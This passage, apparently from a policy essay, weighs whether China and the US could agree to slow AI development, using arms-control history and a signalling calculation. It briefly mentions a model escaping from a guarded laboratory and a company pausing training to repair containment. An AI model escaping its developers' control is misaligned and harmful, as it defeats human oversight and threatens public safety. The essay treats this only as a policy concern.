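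The 2026 record doesn't fit either strategy well. Washington tightened the controls just before a summit at which it sought cooperation, apparently without tying them to a slowdown in AI. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new restrictions will test the truce between the two countries. If China retaliates over chips, the AI dialogue could suffer even though nobody used the controls to bargain over AI.

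### Whether Beijing would keep a deal

Many skeptics expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. The worst precedent is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built the largest secret biological weapons program in history, employing tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, so the Soviet violation is stronger evidence against unverified promises than against agreements with authoritarian governments in general. China has allowed international inspections of its chemical industry since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Inspecting AI would be more intrusive, though, because inspectors might learn commercial and military secrets.

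Another skeptical argument is that Beijing believes arms control weakened the Soviet Union. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Moscow destroyed 1,846 missiles and Washington destroyed 846. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. A Chinese official who connects these events could see an American proposal for mutual limits on AI as an attempt to defeat China without fighting.

The Soviet collapse also supports the opposite lesson, since a long arms race with a richer rival had strained the Soviet economy. A country with less compute might want to avoid the same strain. Xi has blamed the collapse largely on the Soviet party's loss of belief in its own ideals, which has little to do with treaties. So the Soviet example may make Beijing suspicious of unequal terms, but it doesn't show that China would reject or break every agreement.

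The United States might also fail to keep its side of a deal. Trump has withdrawn from international agreements before, including the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and a voluntary accord with six companies gives him little power to make them keep a promise to China. Leicht adds that if even one major developer refused to slow down, there would be almost as much risk as there would be without a slowdown. Beijing can reasonably ask for an American law before it limits Chinese developers.

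### What could change Beijing's position

If Singer is right that evidence of catastrophic risk in Chinese models could change Beijing's position, such evidence would move China from the first row of the table above toward the last, and China would accept terms it now rejects.

Moonshot's decision to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking gives this idea some support, because the company was probably responding to what its own earlier model could do. But Moonshot weakened one dangerous skill and continued development at full speed. Evidence of danger could lead Beijing to impose more safety minimums without limiting the pace of development.

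Chinese leaders may also have different fears than American researchers do. The Guardian article that Leicht and Singer link to for the "fearmongering" remark also reports that China's spy chief warned of a threat to Communist Party rule. A government that worries mainly that AI could weaken the party has a reason to control what AI tells its citizens, but not necessarily to slow research in a guarded laboratory. The risk of a model escaping from that laboratory would be a stronger reason to slow research, since an escaped model would threaten the party's control as well as public safety.

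Beijing can dismiss a warning from an American company as an attempt to hold China back, but it would have more trouble dismissing a test that Chinese researchers had run on a Chinese model. The planned exchange of testing practices would probably help most by getting both countries to run the same tests, so that each could find the danger for itself without having to trust the other's results.

### What one country's restraint signals

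A country that slows down first might persuade its rival that it is serious. There are precedents for that, but also for the rival concluding that the country is in trouble, or that it is trying to deceive its rival by slowing down in public while racing in secret.

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. The two governments were rivals, but both feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons as it fell apart.

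Gorbachev had been less successful in 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials called the move propaganda, partly because the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and could resume whenever they liked. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Soviet officials were even more suspicious when President Nixon decided to end the American biological weapons program in 1969. Many assumed the United States had only hidden its program, and they expanded their own.

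A rival learns more from a signal that an insincere country would be less willing to send. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington is serious about a mutual slowdown. A serious government would call for one 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time, because a government gives up little by talking. After hearing the call, Beijing should raise its estimate only to 39%. If a serious government would stop its developers 60% of the time and an insincere one only 10%, a halt should raise the estimate from 30% to 72%. In the assurance game, the threshold for pausing is 50%, so only the halt would be enough.

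By this standard, the American signals of 2026 were weak. Company leaders asked for a slowdown that their government refused. OpenAI stopped frontier training, but only to repair its containment, which Beijing could easily interpret as a sign of trouble. Anthropic's six-week delay was a greater sacrifice than a statement would have been, but its competitors kept working. Amodei's call for tighter chip controls also makes it easier for Beijing to suspect a trap.

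Xi's support for keeping AI under human control is also a weak signal, because it requires China to give up almost nothing and is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible. The United States has as much reason to doubt it as China has to doubt American companies.

The United States would send a more convincing signal by halting training and internal use at every major developer and giving China some way to confirm the halt. Foreign observers at data centers would provide the clearest evidence, but they would also be the hardest measure to accept. As a smaller step, each government could let the other's experts watch it test a model that is already public. This would risk few secrets and slow nobody down, and it would give the two countries some practice at checking each other's claims before either had to rely on them.
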